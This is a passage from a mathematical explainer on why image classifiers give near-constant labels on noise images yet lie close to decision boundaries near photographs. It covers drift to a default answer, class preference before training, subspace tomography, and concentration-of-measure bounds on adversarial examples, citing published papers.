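2. The vectors for noisy or rotated images lie less along them, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. The loss grows from layer to layer.
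3. The network's bias terms, which are constants added at each layer, then contribute most of the output.
4. When the researchers replaced the internal vector at a late layer with zeros, the constants alone gave an output close to the optimal constant solution.

They saw the same weakening in an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 given sketches and artistic renditions, and in CIFAR-10 networks with and without normalisation layers. They also proved a related result for deep ReLU networks without bias terms, trained by very small gradient steps. If these networks are sufficiently deep and wide, training pushes each layer's matrix towards a single important direction, and an input that misses this direction in any layer produces a very small output.

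This mechanism would keep the label constant while making the probabilities low. Suppose the logit for Bird is 10 higher than those of nine tied classes on a photograph, but only 0.5 higher on noise, because only the bias terms are left. Bird's probability falls from 0.9996 to 0.155, but the label is still Bird. When the logits are this close, tiny differences between the bias terms determine the label. That could be why two networks trained on the same photographs label noise differently, one as bird and the other as cat.

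Real networks often don't get close to an even split. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.825 on blurred noise, below its 0.949 on test images but far above the 0.1 of an even split. The ImageNet networks that Picard and colleagues tested were highly confident on several kinds of featureless image. Inception-v4's weak preference for Kite fits the drift better.

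The researchers also found exceptions. Adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits strengthened the internal signal instead of weakening it, and predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. In a network that estimated ages from photographs of faces, predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but not when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. With the noise, the network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Noise can therefore act as strong evidence for a class if the network has learned to associate it with rough texture.

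The drift is consistent with the theorem about rays, because an input can be unusual without being large. Multiplying an image by 100 strengthens whatever signal its direction produces, but replacing the image with noise of similar size changes the direction, and the network may respond only weakly to the new one.

### Class preferences before training

In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) traced the near-constant labels of untrained networks to design choices such as the activation function. They passed CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and cats through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With tanh activations and average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its mean, the networks most often split the photographs about evenly between the two labels. With ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, most networks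 gave every photograph the same label.

A ReLU never returns a negative number, so each hidden unit's average over many images is positive. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights and adds them up, which gives each class a fixed offset that doesn't depend on the image. If the offsets of two classes differ by more than the scores vary from image to image, one class nearly always gets the highest score. Tanh returns negative and positive values equally often on suitably centred inputs, so they cancel in the average.

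Depth makes the preference stronger because it brings different inputs together. Take two inputs whose vectors have cosine similarity ρ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After a very wide random ReLU layer, their similarity is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ·(π − arccos ρ))/π,

which is larger than ρ for every ρ below 1. If ρ is the similarity of two noise images after the last hidden layer, the variance of the offsets and the variance from image to image are in the ratio ρ to 1 − ρ. The table shows what this means for a very wide ReLU network with two classes and no bias terms. Raw noise has pixel values from 0 to 1, and centred noise has 0.5 subtracted from each value.

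| Hidden layers | Similarity, raw noise | Networks that give one class at least 90% of raw noise | Similarity, centred noise | Networks that give one class at least 90% of centred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 51% | 0.32 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 63% | 0.74 | 44% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 90% | 0.99 | 89% |

Raw noise images start with a similarity of 0.75 because all their pixel values are positive. Centring removes this similarity, which is why preprocessing has a strong effect in shallow networks, though it has almost no effect after 50 layers.

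Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network, and their position affects how strongly an untrained network prefers some classes over others. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that normalising after the ReLU gives untrained networks a nearly even split between classes. Normalising before the ReLU, the usual order in ResNet-18 and DenseNet, often preserves or strengthens the preference, depending on the network's depth and the type of normalisation. The paper also links the preference to older work on random networks, which distinguishes an ordered phase from a chaotic one by whether the signals from different inputs become more or less alike with depth.

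Training has to remove a network's preference for one class on photographs, because a network with 95 per cent accuracy on ten equally common classes can't assign more than 15 per cent of the images to any one of them. But ordinary training never includes noise images, so nothing in the loss directly corrects a preference on those.

Some evidence already counts against a simple version of this explanation. The favoured class in an untrained network depends on its random starting weights, so retraining from new weights should often change the label for noise. When Dai retrained a CIFAR-10 network from different starting weights, the network still labelled noise as bird. The architecture may have kept the labels uniform in that network, but something in the data or the training must have made that label bird.

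### Telling the explanations apart

A few measurements on uniform noise would distinguish between these mechanisms. They require at most ordinary training runs and one backward pass per noise image.

| Mechanism | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small typical gradients | Root-mean-square gradients of logits and probabilities | Both are small compared with K |
| Saturated softmax | The same gradients, and the top probability | Logit gradients are large, probability gradients are small, and the top probability is near 1 |
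| Drift to a default answer | Internal signal strength, and outputs after training with unequal class sizes | The signal weakens in later layers, and outputs follow the class sizes |
| Preference before training | Labels for the same noise before and after training, from many starting weights | The favoured class often survives training and varies with the starting weights |

Changing the class sizes is a good way to distinguish a drift to the default answer from smoothness alone. If half of the training photographs were frogs, the drift would give Frog a probability near 0.5 on noise, whereas smoothness alone doesn't determine which value the output settles on.

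*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* includes a similar experiment that changes the loss instead of the class sizes. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignored its input would predict 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. Adding noise to the test images moved the predictions towards these values and made the network abstain more often. None of the other three mechanisms would produce these particular values, so this is good evidence that drift occurs on noisy photographs. Pure noise is farther from the data, and the confident predictions there suggest that the drift doesn't always continue that far.

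### High dimension alone is not enough

A function of 3,072 coordinates can vary rapidly over noise. For example, parity labels an image "even" if an even number of its pixel values exceed 0.5, and "odd" otherwise. Each label covers exactly half of the cube. On the straight line between two noise images, about 1,536 pixel values cross 0.5, and the label changes each time, roughly once every 0.015 units, so a random slice plotted on a grid with points half a unit apart would look like static.

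A smooth version of parity separates outputs from labels completely. Let the probability of "even" be

f(x) = ½ + ½·cos(πx₁)·cos(πx₂)·…·cos(πxₙ).

Each cosine is negative when its pixel value exceeds 0.5, so the product is positive exactly when an even number of pixels exceed 0.5. K is π/2, which is far too large for the lemma to be useful here. But for a typical noise image the product is around 10⁻⁹²⁵ in size, so the output is almost exactly ½ nearly everywhere. This is an extreme case of a large K with small typical gradients. A plot of the exact output would look flat even though the exact labels would look like random noise.

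The outputs of other functions vary too. A network with a single hidden unit can compute ½ + ½·sin(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ). Over CIFAR-10-sized noise, the sum inside the sine has a standard deviation of 16, which is more than two full cycles, so the output covers the full range from 0 to 1. The plot of a random slice has parallel stripes, typically with three or four cycles between two corners of the triangle. K is about 28, smaller than for an untrained ReLU network.

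In deep networks with large random weights and sine activations, even neighbouring inputs can produce practically unrelated outputs. If the inputs to each hidden unit have a variance of 10, a very wide layer changes the similarity of two inputs from ρ to sinh(10ρ)/sinh(10). The similarity of two raw noise images falls from 0.75 to 0.08 after one layer and below 0.0001 after two. For neighbouring grid points half a unit apart, it falls from 0.9999 to about 0.001 after five layers.

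This is the chaotic phase. The cube and noise are the same as for the ReLU networks whose similarity rises to 0.99, so the difference comes entirely from the activation function and the weights. Large weights alone wouldn't have this effect in a ReLU network without bias terms, because multiplying all its weights by 10 only rescales the logits and leaves the labels the same.

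## Random directions and subspaces around a real input

Slices through noise stay far from every photograph, so they can't show how a network behaves near real data. To see that, we can start at a correctly labelled photograph and move in a random direction. The nearest decision boundary is often only a fraction of a unit away, but we usually have to move much further in a random direction to reach one, because that direction is almost perpendicular to the one in which the output changes fastest.

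### The factor of √n

Take a linear classifier with two classes. The winning class leads its rival by f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed vector and b is a fixed number. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which this lead is 0. The distance from a photograph x to the boundary depends on the direction:

1. Moving x by a distance t along a direction v of length one changes the lead by t·(w·v).
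2. The lead falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. The nearest point of the boundary is therefore at a distance of r = f(x)/‖w‖.
3. In a random direction, the lead changes by only ‖w‖·|cos θ| per unit, where θ is the angle between v and w. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis runs along w, cos θ is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's n coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√n.
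4. The line through x along v meets the boundary at a distance of r/|cos θ|, or typically about r√n.

The factor √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. It comes from the same concentration of measure that makes the classifier's output nearly constant on random slices, because cos θ is a smooth function of v on a high-dimensional sphere.

The distance to the boundary varies a lot between random lines. The cosine is nearly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so for CIFAR-10 the distance is more than 82r along half of all random lines. It is within 21r along only about one line in a hundred.

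A step of length r√n, spread over n pixel values, changes each value by about r. If the nearest boundary is 0.25 away, the shortest perturbation that reaches it changes a typical pixel value by about 1/255 of the brightness range. A random step of length 0.25√n adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, which is almost as much contrast as a uniform noise image has, and pushes many values below 0 or above 1.

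Within a random subspace of m dimensions, the direction that reaches the boundary soonest is the projection of w onto the subspace. After a suitable rotation, projecting keeps m of w's n coordinates, so the squared length of the projection averages m/n of the original. The boundary is therefore about r√(n/m) away along this direction. The table shows the result for a boundary at r = 0.25.

| Dimensions searched (m) | Factor √(n/m), CIFAR-10 | Distance to boundary, CIFAR-10 | Typical change per pixel value, out of 255 | Factor √(n/m), 224 × 224 |
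|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 13.9 | 64 | 388 |
| 2 | 39 | 9.8 | 45 | 274 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 20 | 123 |
| 72 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 46 |
| all | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1 |

Most of the reduction in distance comes from the first few dimensions. With 72 of the 3,072 dimensions (2.3 per cent), the distance is already an eighth of that needed along a single random line.

### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √(n/m) rule for linear classifiers with any number of classes, then extended it to curved boundaries. For ten classes and m = 250, their linear theorem puts the distance between 0.85 and 1.22 times r√(n/m) with at least 97.8 per cent probability. For a single line, the range at the same probability is 0.22 to about 1,650 times r√n, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary.

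They measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, then do the same for the other side. R is the smallest of these radii over the whole boundary, and it is infinite for a flat boundary. They treat each pair of classes separately because a point where three classes meet is a sharp corner even for a linear classifier.

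The rule still holds, with slightly wider limits, if the boundary's radius of curvature R is large enough. Over a distance s, the boundary bends away from a flat one by about s²/(2R). A search in m dimensions covers a distance of about s = r√(n/m), so the bend is about r²n/(2mR). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rn/(2m).

This condition is severe for a single random line. With r = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, rn/2 is 384, about seven times the diagonal of the cube, and the constants in the theorem raise the required radius to at least 3,840. For a subspace with m = 250 dimensions, the required radius is only about 23. The condition is therefore much easier to meet for subspaces with hundreds of dimensions than for the lines and planes that researchers plot.

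Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four trained networks: LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation in the full space and in a random subspace. They then divided the ratio of the subspace length to the full-space length by √(n/m), so a perfect match would give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 for subspaces with anywhere from 1/100 of the dimensions to all of them. At 1/100, the average was 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.19) and 1.04 for VGG-19 (standard deviation 0.08).

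This is good evidence that the boundaries around photographs are nearly flat at the distances these searches cover. But 1/100 of the dimensions is still about 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,505 for ImageNet, so the averages don't include planes. One example with smaller m uses a photograph that VGG-F labels "cauliflower". Noise in one random direction changes the label to "artichoke" but is plainly visible. The best perturbation in a random ten-dimensional subspace gives the same wrong label and is much harder to see.

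Fawzi and colleagues also plotted a few planes spanned by the worst-case direction and one random direction. The boundaries were almost straight except where several classes met. This supports the flatness assumption, though a few planes aren't enough to determine the smallest R over an entire boundary.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often an attack succeeds rather than how large a perturbation it needs. They gave the attack a fixed budget ε and confined it to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, redrawn for every image. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. When ε limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the success rate depended almost entirely on the product ε·√(m/n), and curves for different values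 of m coincided when plotted against it.

The rule changes if ε limits the change to each pixel value. A linear classifier's lead then falls by at most ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the values the attack can change, and this sum is proportional to m. An attack on a random 1 per cent of the values therefore needs 100 times the budget per value, compared with ten times the budget when ε limits Euclidean length. The ImageNet measurements matched this rule too. Success fell substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10 per cent of the dimensions.

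### Adversarial steps in random networks

Training isn't needed for a boundary to be this close. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, random weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. For an input of length √n, three facts hold with high probability:

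1. The output is at most a constant, whatever n is.
2. The length of the gradient is at least a constant.
3. The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √n.

The output is therefore nearly linear around the input, and one step of constant length along the gradient, towards zero output, is enough to change the output's sign. Relative to the length of the input, the step is of order 1/√n. A CIFAR-10-sized noise image has a length of about 32, so the step is some constant times 0.58. The proof covers smooth activation functions and ReLU, as long as the number of hidden units doesn't grow exponentially with n.

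*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. ReLU gradients jump whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, so the proof depends on showing that few units switch within the relevant distance. The bound on the step grows exponentially with depth. If depth instead grows as a power of n, the network's function can become essentially constant, which rules out adversarial perturbations. This is the extreme form of the class preference that untrained deep networks show on noise.

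In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activations. They also explain why the step can't be much shorter in general. For a linear function with random weights w, the output w·x is typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√n, so even the shortest step to the boundary has length about ‖x‖/√n.

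The input in these theorems can be any fixed image, including a photograph, because the randomness is in the weights. A step of about ‖x‖/√n in the best direction reaches a boundary. By the √n rule, a step in a random direction must be √n times as long, or about ‖x‖, the length of the image vector. This is only an estimate, because the near-linearity isn't guaranteed over such a distance. But it shows how the output can change little for a long way along a random line, even when a boundary lies close to the starting point.

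Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep this near-linear behaviour. The measurements on trained networks suggest that many do, at least close to photographs.

### Subspace tomography

The experiments so far accept any wrong label. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, asked for something harder: how many random dimensions does a search need to reach one particular class? Their method, which they call subspace tomography, works as follows:

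1. Pick a target class, such as Frog, and a training image x₀ from a different class.
2. Draw m random perpendicular directions of length one. Together with x₀, they define a flat m-dimensional slice of input space.
3. Start at x₀ and use gradient descent to adjust the m coordinates within the slice, so that the network's probability for Frog rises as far as possible.
4. Record the highest probability reached, and repeat with new images and directions for each value of m.
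5. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results, and read off the m at which the probability reaches 50 per cent. This is the critical dimension.

The search can only move along a line when the subspace dimension m is 1, but when m = n it can go anywhere and usually reaches the target. For a ResNet20 with more than 90 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the critical dimension was below about 72 for all ten classes. A random subspace with a small fraction of the 3,072 input dimensions was therefore enough to turn a photograph of one class into an input that the network labels as any other chosen class.

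Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension of a class as n minus its critical dimension. This dimension exceeds 3,000 for all ten classes. The definition is based on flat subspaces, which normally meet when placed at random only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three-dimensional space, for example, two planes normally meet but two lines don't. So if slices with 72 dimensions reliably meet the Frog region, that region behaves like a flat subspace with at least 3,000 dimensions.

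A region's effective dimension measures how wide the region looks from x₀, and can differ from its ordinary dimension. The set of inputs with a Frog probability above 50 per cent is normally a solid piece of input space, so its ordinary dimension is 3,072 however small it is.

### Gaussian width and Gordon's theorem

We can define how wide the class region looks from x₀ by projecting it onto a sphere of radius 1 around x₀. Each point of the region becomes a direction, and S is the set of these directions. A flat slice through x₀ that contains a direction also contains every point along it, so the slice meets the region exactly when it contains a direction in S.

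The Gaussian width of S is

w(S) = E max (g·x), with the maximum over all x in S,

where g is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers and E is the average over g. In words, draw a random g, find the direction in S that reaches furthest along it, and average the result. A single direction has a width of 0, since g·x is positive as often as negative. If S contains every direction in a flat subspace of q dimensions, its width is about √q. For the whole sphere it is about √n. The square w(S)² therefore plays the role of a dimension, and Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension this way.

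Yehoram Gordon's escape theorem of 1988 connects this width to random slices. Let a be the average length of a vector of n − m standard Gaussian numbers, which is just under √(n − m). *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the theorem in this form: if w(S) is less than a, a random m-dimensional subspace meets S with probability at most

(7/2)·e^(−(a − w(S))²/18).

A hit becomes likely only when w(S)² gets close to n − m. This is the rule for flat subspaces, with w(S)² in place of the target's dimension.

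The theorem shows that a random slice probably misses a narrow set, but it doesn't guarantee that a slice hits a wide one. The experiment found hits, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the width of the set. If random 72-dimensional slices reach a class at least half the time, the formula must give at least 0.5. Since a is about 54.8, w(S) must then be at least 48.9, which makes the effective dimension at least about 2,390. The published figure of more than 3,000 is higher because its calculation is based on a perfectly sharp threshold.

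A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because gradient descent can get stuck and miss inputs in the slice that the network would classify as frogs. The measured critical dimension may therefore be too high, and the effective dimension too low.

### What changes the critical dimension

Fort and colleagues repeated the measurement on many networks. The critical dimension was stable when they retrained a ResNet from new starting weights, and it was also small compared with 3,072 for a Vision Transformer with more than 97 per cent test accuracy. Other changes had clear effects:

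| Change | Critical dimension | Effective dimension of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels instead of real ones | rises | falls |
| Wider network | falls | rises |
| More training images | falls | rises |
| Averaging several networks | rises | falls |

To test random labels, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a ResNet20 until it had memorised all of them. Each class then consisted of unrelated photographs, and a search needed many more dimensions to reach it. To test training-set size, they trained networks on between 250 and 50,000 images, each to 100 per cent training accuracy. The critical dimension fell as the training set grew, and fell again when they added altered copies of the images. They suggest that more examples let the network join up small, separate regions of the same class.

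The effect of averaging has a simpler explanation. A group of networks gives Frog an average probability above 50 per cent only if many of its members assign Frog a substantial probability. If the Frog regions of separately trained networks are oriented roughly at random, each extra network adds a constraint, and the critical dimension should grow in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues found roughly proportional growth for small groups. Averaging was the only change they tried that improved accuracy while making the classes harder to reach.

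Networks with a low critical dimension were also more accurate on noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. This is surprising at first, because a low critical dimension means that other classes are easy to reach. The comparison used WideResNets of many widths, and wider networks had both lower critical dimensions and higher accuracy, so width could account for at least part of the correlation.

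Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found the opposite pattern for adversarial perturbations. Among the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, those more robust to these perturbations had classes of lower dimension. They used a different measure of dimension, and robustness to random corruption isn't the same as robustness to a chosen perturbation, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, the results mean that a high effective dimension is neither good nor bad in itself.

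### Why a plane can be flat when 72 dimensions are enough

A plot of a random plane may show only one class, while a search in 72 random dimensions can reach any class. The search reaches more classes partly because it has more dimensions to move in and partly because it follows the gradient.

In a simple model, the Frog region is a cone containing all directions from the starting photograph within an angle φ of some central direction. The squared Gaussian width of this cone is about n·sin²φ, so the critical dimension is about n·cos²φ. A critical dimension of 72 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, close to the 90 degrees at which the cone would fill half of space. But the cone contains only about one direction in 10¹⁷, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are close to 90 degrees from its centre.

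| Method | Chance of reaching the cone |
|---|---|
| One random direction | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Complete search of a random plane | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Complete search of a random 72-dimensional slice | about one half |

Random sampling would never find such a region, and neither would plotting a random plane, however fine the grid. Searching 72 dimensions finds it about half the time.

The extra dimensions help only if the search uses the gradient. A random point in a 72-dimensional slice still lies in a random direction from the photograph, so the slope in that direction is typically about 1/√n of the gradient's length, the same as along a random line. A grid search could not replace the gradient, because with 50 points along each axis it would need about 10¹²² evaluations in 72 dimensions, compared with 2,500 in a plane.

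Whether a random plane shows a constant output also depends on the size of the plotted window. If the nearest boundary is 0.25 away and stays flat, a random plane through the photograph typically meets it about 10 units from the photograph. A plot extending one unit on each side would almost certainly be a single colour, but one as wide as the triangles in the 2022 noise slices, with sides of about 22.6 units, could well contain a boundary.

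### Whether the search stayed among valid images

A flat slice extends forever, but an image's pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues describe no step that enforces this. Their search adjusts the m coordinates freely, so some of the inputs it found may have pixel values outside that range. The critical dimension of 72 therefore applies to the network's whole input space, and a search restricted to valid pixel values might need more dimensions.

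The linear estimate suggests that the broader finding also holds inside the cube. By that estimate, a 72-dimensional search from a photograph with a boundary 0.25 away would change each pixel value by about 0.03, leaving most values in range. Reaching a particular class with 50 per cent probability takes a longer step than reaching the nearest boundary, but the step could be several times as long before clipping affected most values.

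Godfrey and colleagues clipped their perturbed images to the valid range, and attacks in small random subspaces still worked. When the subspace consists of individual pixel values, clipping keeps the image within that range. When its directions mix many pixels, their method projects the clipped change back onto the subspace, which can push a few values slightly out of range. They counted any wrong label as a success, so their results don't give a critical dimension for each class.

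Salvatore and colleagues searched for images of particular classes inside the cube, using all n dimensions. They started from uniform noise and moved the image up the gradient of the target class's probability, clipping it to the cube after every step, until the probability exceeded 90 per cent. They then used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the resulting images spread over. This ratio equals n if the images vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary along a single line. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

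Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its own participation ratio is n. If a search moves each noise image only a short way, the results will also have a ratio near n, whatever the shape of the class region. The high ratio is therefore mainly evidence that confident examples of every class lie close to typical noise images. The distances support this, since the squared distance moved was close to 0 for the classes with the highest dimension. It was about 600 for the classes with the lowest dimension, in the most robust networks, which is slightly more than the 512 between two independent noise images.

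An ordinary network can give almost every noise image the same label even though confident examples of every other class lie a short distance from each of those images. A random slice through noise doesn't show these examples because the steps that lead to them are almost perpendicular to any random plane.

One plot by Fort and colleagues seems to contradict this. It shows a random two-dimensional slice of input space for three separately trained ResNets, with four different classes above 50 per cent probability in long, narrow regions. Under the cone model, a random plane would practically never meet even one such region.

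The most likely explanation is that the plot extends far outside the cube. It has no stated scale, and nothing confines the plane to the cube. Hein and colleagues proved that, far outside the cube, a ReLU network's logits grow in proportion to the distance along each ray, so different directions can lead to confident predictions of different classes. That would produce long regions like these. A gradient search that starts at a photograph might never travel far enough to find them, which would explain why the critical dimension is well above two for the same kind of network. The cone is also only a model, and real class regions can have several separate parts. Settling the question would require plotting the same plane with a marked scale and an outline of where it leaves the cube.

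## What concentration implies for robustness

An ordinary network can label almost every noise image Bird even though each of those images lies close to images with other labels. The isoperimetric inequality explains both facts. It guarantees that when a set fills at least half the cube, nearly all the remaining images lie close to it. The implications for a network depend on which set we choose.

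### Outputs and labels

The lemma shows that an output is nearly constant by using the set of images where the output is at most its median. K must be small so that the output can't rise far over a short distance.

To show that decision boundaries are close, we choose the set of images that the network doesn't label Frog. If Frog covers at most half the cube, this set fills at least half, so at most a fraction e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies further than ε from it. All remaining Frog images are within ε of an image with a different label. This argument doesn't involve K, so it holds for any way of dividing the cube into labels.

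Points in smaller regions are closer to the edge. If Frog covers half the cube, at least 79 per cent of the noise images labelled Frog lie within 0.5 of an image with a different label. If Frog covers 10 per cent, the figure is at least 94 per cent, and if it covers 1 per cent, at least 98 per cent. By comparison, two noise images are about 22.6 apart. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises earlier results of this kind: if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few regions of non-negligible volume, most points have a nearby point in a different region.

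At most one label can cover more than half the cube. For that label, the guaranteed distance to another label depends on the total volume of the others. If the others cover one part in 10¹⁰ of the cube, half of all noise images are within 2.5 of one of them. If they cover only one part in 10¹⁰⁰, the distance rises to 8.5. No sample of noise images would ever include such a label, yet a typical noise image would be much closer to it than to another noise image.

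A random slice with only one label doesn't show that decision boundaries are far away, because the shortest path to another label is almost perpendicular to a random plane.

A smooth network with one dominant label can have distant decision boundaries, but only if the other labels occupy almost no volume. Suppose that on half of all noise images, the probability of Bird exceeds that of every other label by at least 0.2, and that each of these margins changes by at most K = 0.1 per unit of distance. Those images are then at least 2 units from any image with another label. By the isoperimetric inequality, the other labels cover less than one part in three million of the cube.

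### Photographs and the density factor U

These statements are about uniform noise. To extend them to photographs, Shafahi and colleagues assume that the images of each class have a probability density on the cube. Let U be the maximum of this density for one class, say frogs. If frog images were uniform noise, U would be 1. The more tightly they cluster, the larger U is.

Suppose the classifier assigns the label Frog to at most half the cube. The theorem, with its exponent corrected, guarantees that a random frog image has a probability of at least

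1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

of either being misclassified already or having an adversarial example within a distance ε. The proof takes only one more step. The images that are safely inside the Frog region have a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), and a set of that volume can contain at most U times as much of the frog distribution.

The theorem applies even to a classifier that labels every real image correctly. Its definition of adversarial includes any change to an image that moves the classifier's output away from the original label, even if a person would also no longer call the changed image a frog.

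With U = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee is 99.3 per cent. But U can grow exponentially with n. If frog images were spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of length s, U would be 1/sⁿ. For CIFAR-10, the guarantee at ε = 1 disappears once s falls below about 0.998. At ε = 10, a large perturbation for such a small image, it disappears below about 0.90. Restricting every pixel to nine tenths of its range is therefore enough to remove the guarantee, and real photographs are far more restricted than that.

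The bound also depends on how we measure perturbations. If an attacker can change every pixel value by at most ε, the theorem gives the same formula, which is useless for the small values of ε that matter in practice. No much stronger bound can hold for all classifiers. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one chosen pixel value exceeds 0.5, an attacker limited to 8/255 per value can change the label of only about 6 per cent of noise images. If the attacker can instead change a limited number of values by any amount, the bound is strong again. For uniform noise of CIFAR-10 size, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough to change the label of at least 99 per cent of the images in a class region that covers at most half the cube.

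Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways to escape their theorem:

- **Data with no volume.** If images lie on a thin manifold, U is infinite. Adding a little noise to each pixel value gives the data some volume and makes U finite, but U can still be enormous.
- **A "don't know" label.** The classifier could refuse to label most of the cube. An attacker could still push images into the refused region.
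- **Computational difficulty.** Adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) closes this escape for data with independent coordinates, where an algorithm can find the perturbations in polynomial time if the classifier's error rate isn't negligible.

They also show that a larger n doesn't by itself make a classification problem harder to defend. If each pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a b × b block of identical pixels, the image has b² times as many coordinates, and the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier is exactly b times as long. The change per pixel is therefore the same as before. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on enlarged digits were easier to fool, but adversarially trained ones roughly followed the predicted scaling.

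### Classifiers that already make errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose the inputs are uniform noise from the cube, each with a correct label, and the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of them:

1. Assume that fewer than half of all inputs lie within 0.93 of an error. The inputs further away then fill at least half the cube.
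2. Expand this set of distant inputs by 0.93. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now covers more than 99 per cent of the cube, so it must include some of the errors. But that puts an error within 0.93 of an input that was supposed to be further away, which is a contradiction.
3. At least half of all inputs are therefore within 0.93 of an error. Expand this half by another 0.93, and it covers at least 99 per cent of the cube.

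So 99 per cent of inputs are within 1.86 of an error. The same reasoning works for any data distribution in which sets holding half the probability expand this quickly. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many examples, including Gaussian noise and uniform points on a sphere. In these spaces, for a fixed error rate, the perturbation needed to reach an error, relative to the size of a typical input, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

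This result assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the data distribution itself is concentrated. Unlike the theorem with U, it doesn't limit how much of the space each label covers. A density bounded by U doesn't guarantee concentration, because a class could consist of two tight clusters far apart. We have to measure whether photographs are concentrated in this sense.

### When robust classifiers exist

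People recognise photographs despite small perturbations, so a theorem that ruled out all robust classifiers for photographs would have to be wrong. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, identify the property of the data that determines whether a robust classifier exists. They call it concentration, but "localisation" is a less confusing name because the property concerns where the data lies, not how sets expand.

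A class is localised if nearly all of its images fit into a set of volume at most C·e^(−an), for some constant C and positive rate a. Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier on a ball of radius 1 can withstand perturbations of length a on nearly all images only if at least one class is localised at rate a. An image can withstand these perturbations only if it lies deeper than a inside its label's region, and removing a layer of thickness a from any region in the ball leaves at most a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of that region's volume, which is less than e^(−an).

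For CIFAR-10, we can put the cube inside a ball of radius 27.7. Withstanding perturbations of length 0.28 corresponds to a = 0.01, so almost all the images of at least one class must fit into less than one part in 10¹³ of that label's region. This requirement is mild, because photographs occupy a far smaller fraction of the cube.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which requires that almost none of a class's images lie within 2a of the other classes' sets. Under both conditions, there is a robust classifier that assigns each class its own set plus a margin of a, and resolves the few overlaps with a small loss of accuracy.

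One of their examples places half the data close to a single point on a sphere and spreads the other half over the rest. The density near the point is unbounded, so U is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. A flat cut that separates the area around the point from the rest of the sphere classifies the data robustly. The earlier theorems still hold, because they assume data that is more spread out. The proof only shows that a suitable classifier exists, so it doesn't help anyone train a robust network on photographs.

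### Measured concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers can estimate concentration directly by searching for the error region that expands least. They take sets containing, say, 5 per cent of all images, and count how many images lie within the allowed perturbation of each set. If even the smallest expansion covers most of the data, no classifier with 5 per cent error can be robust.

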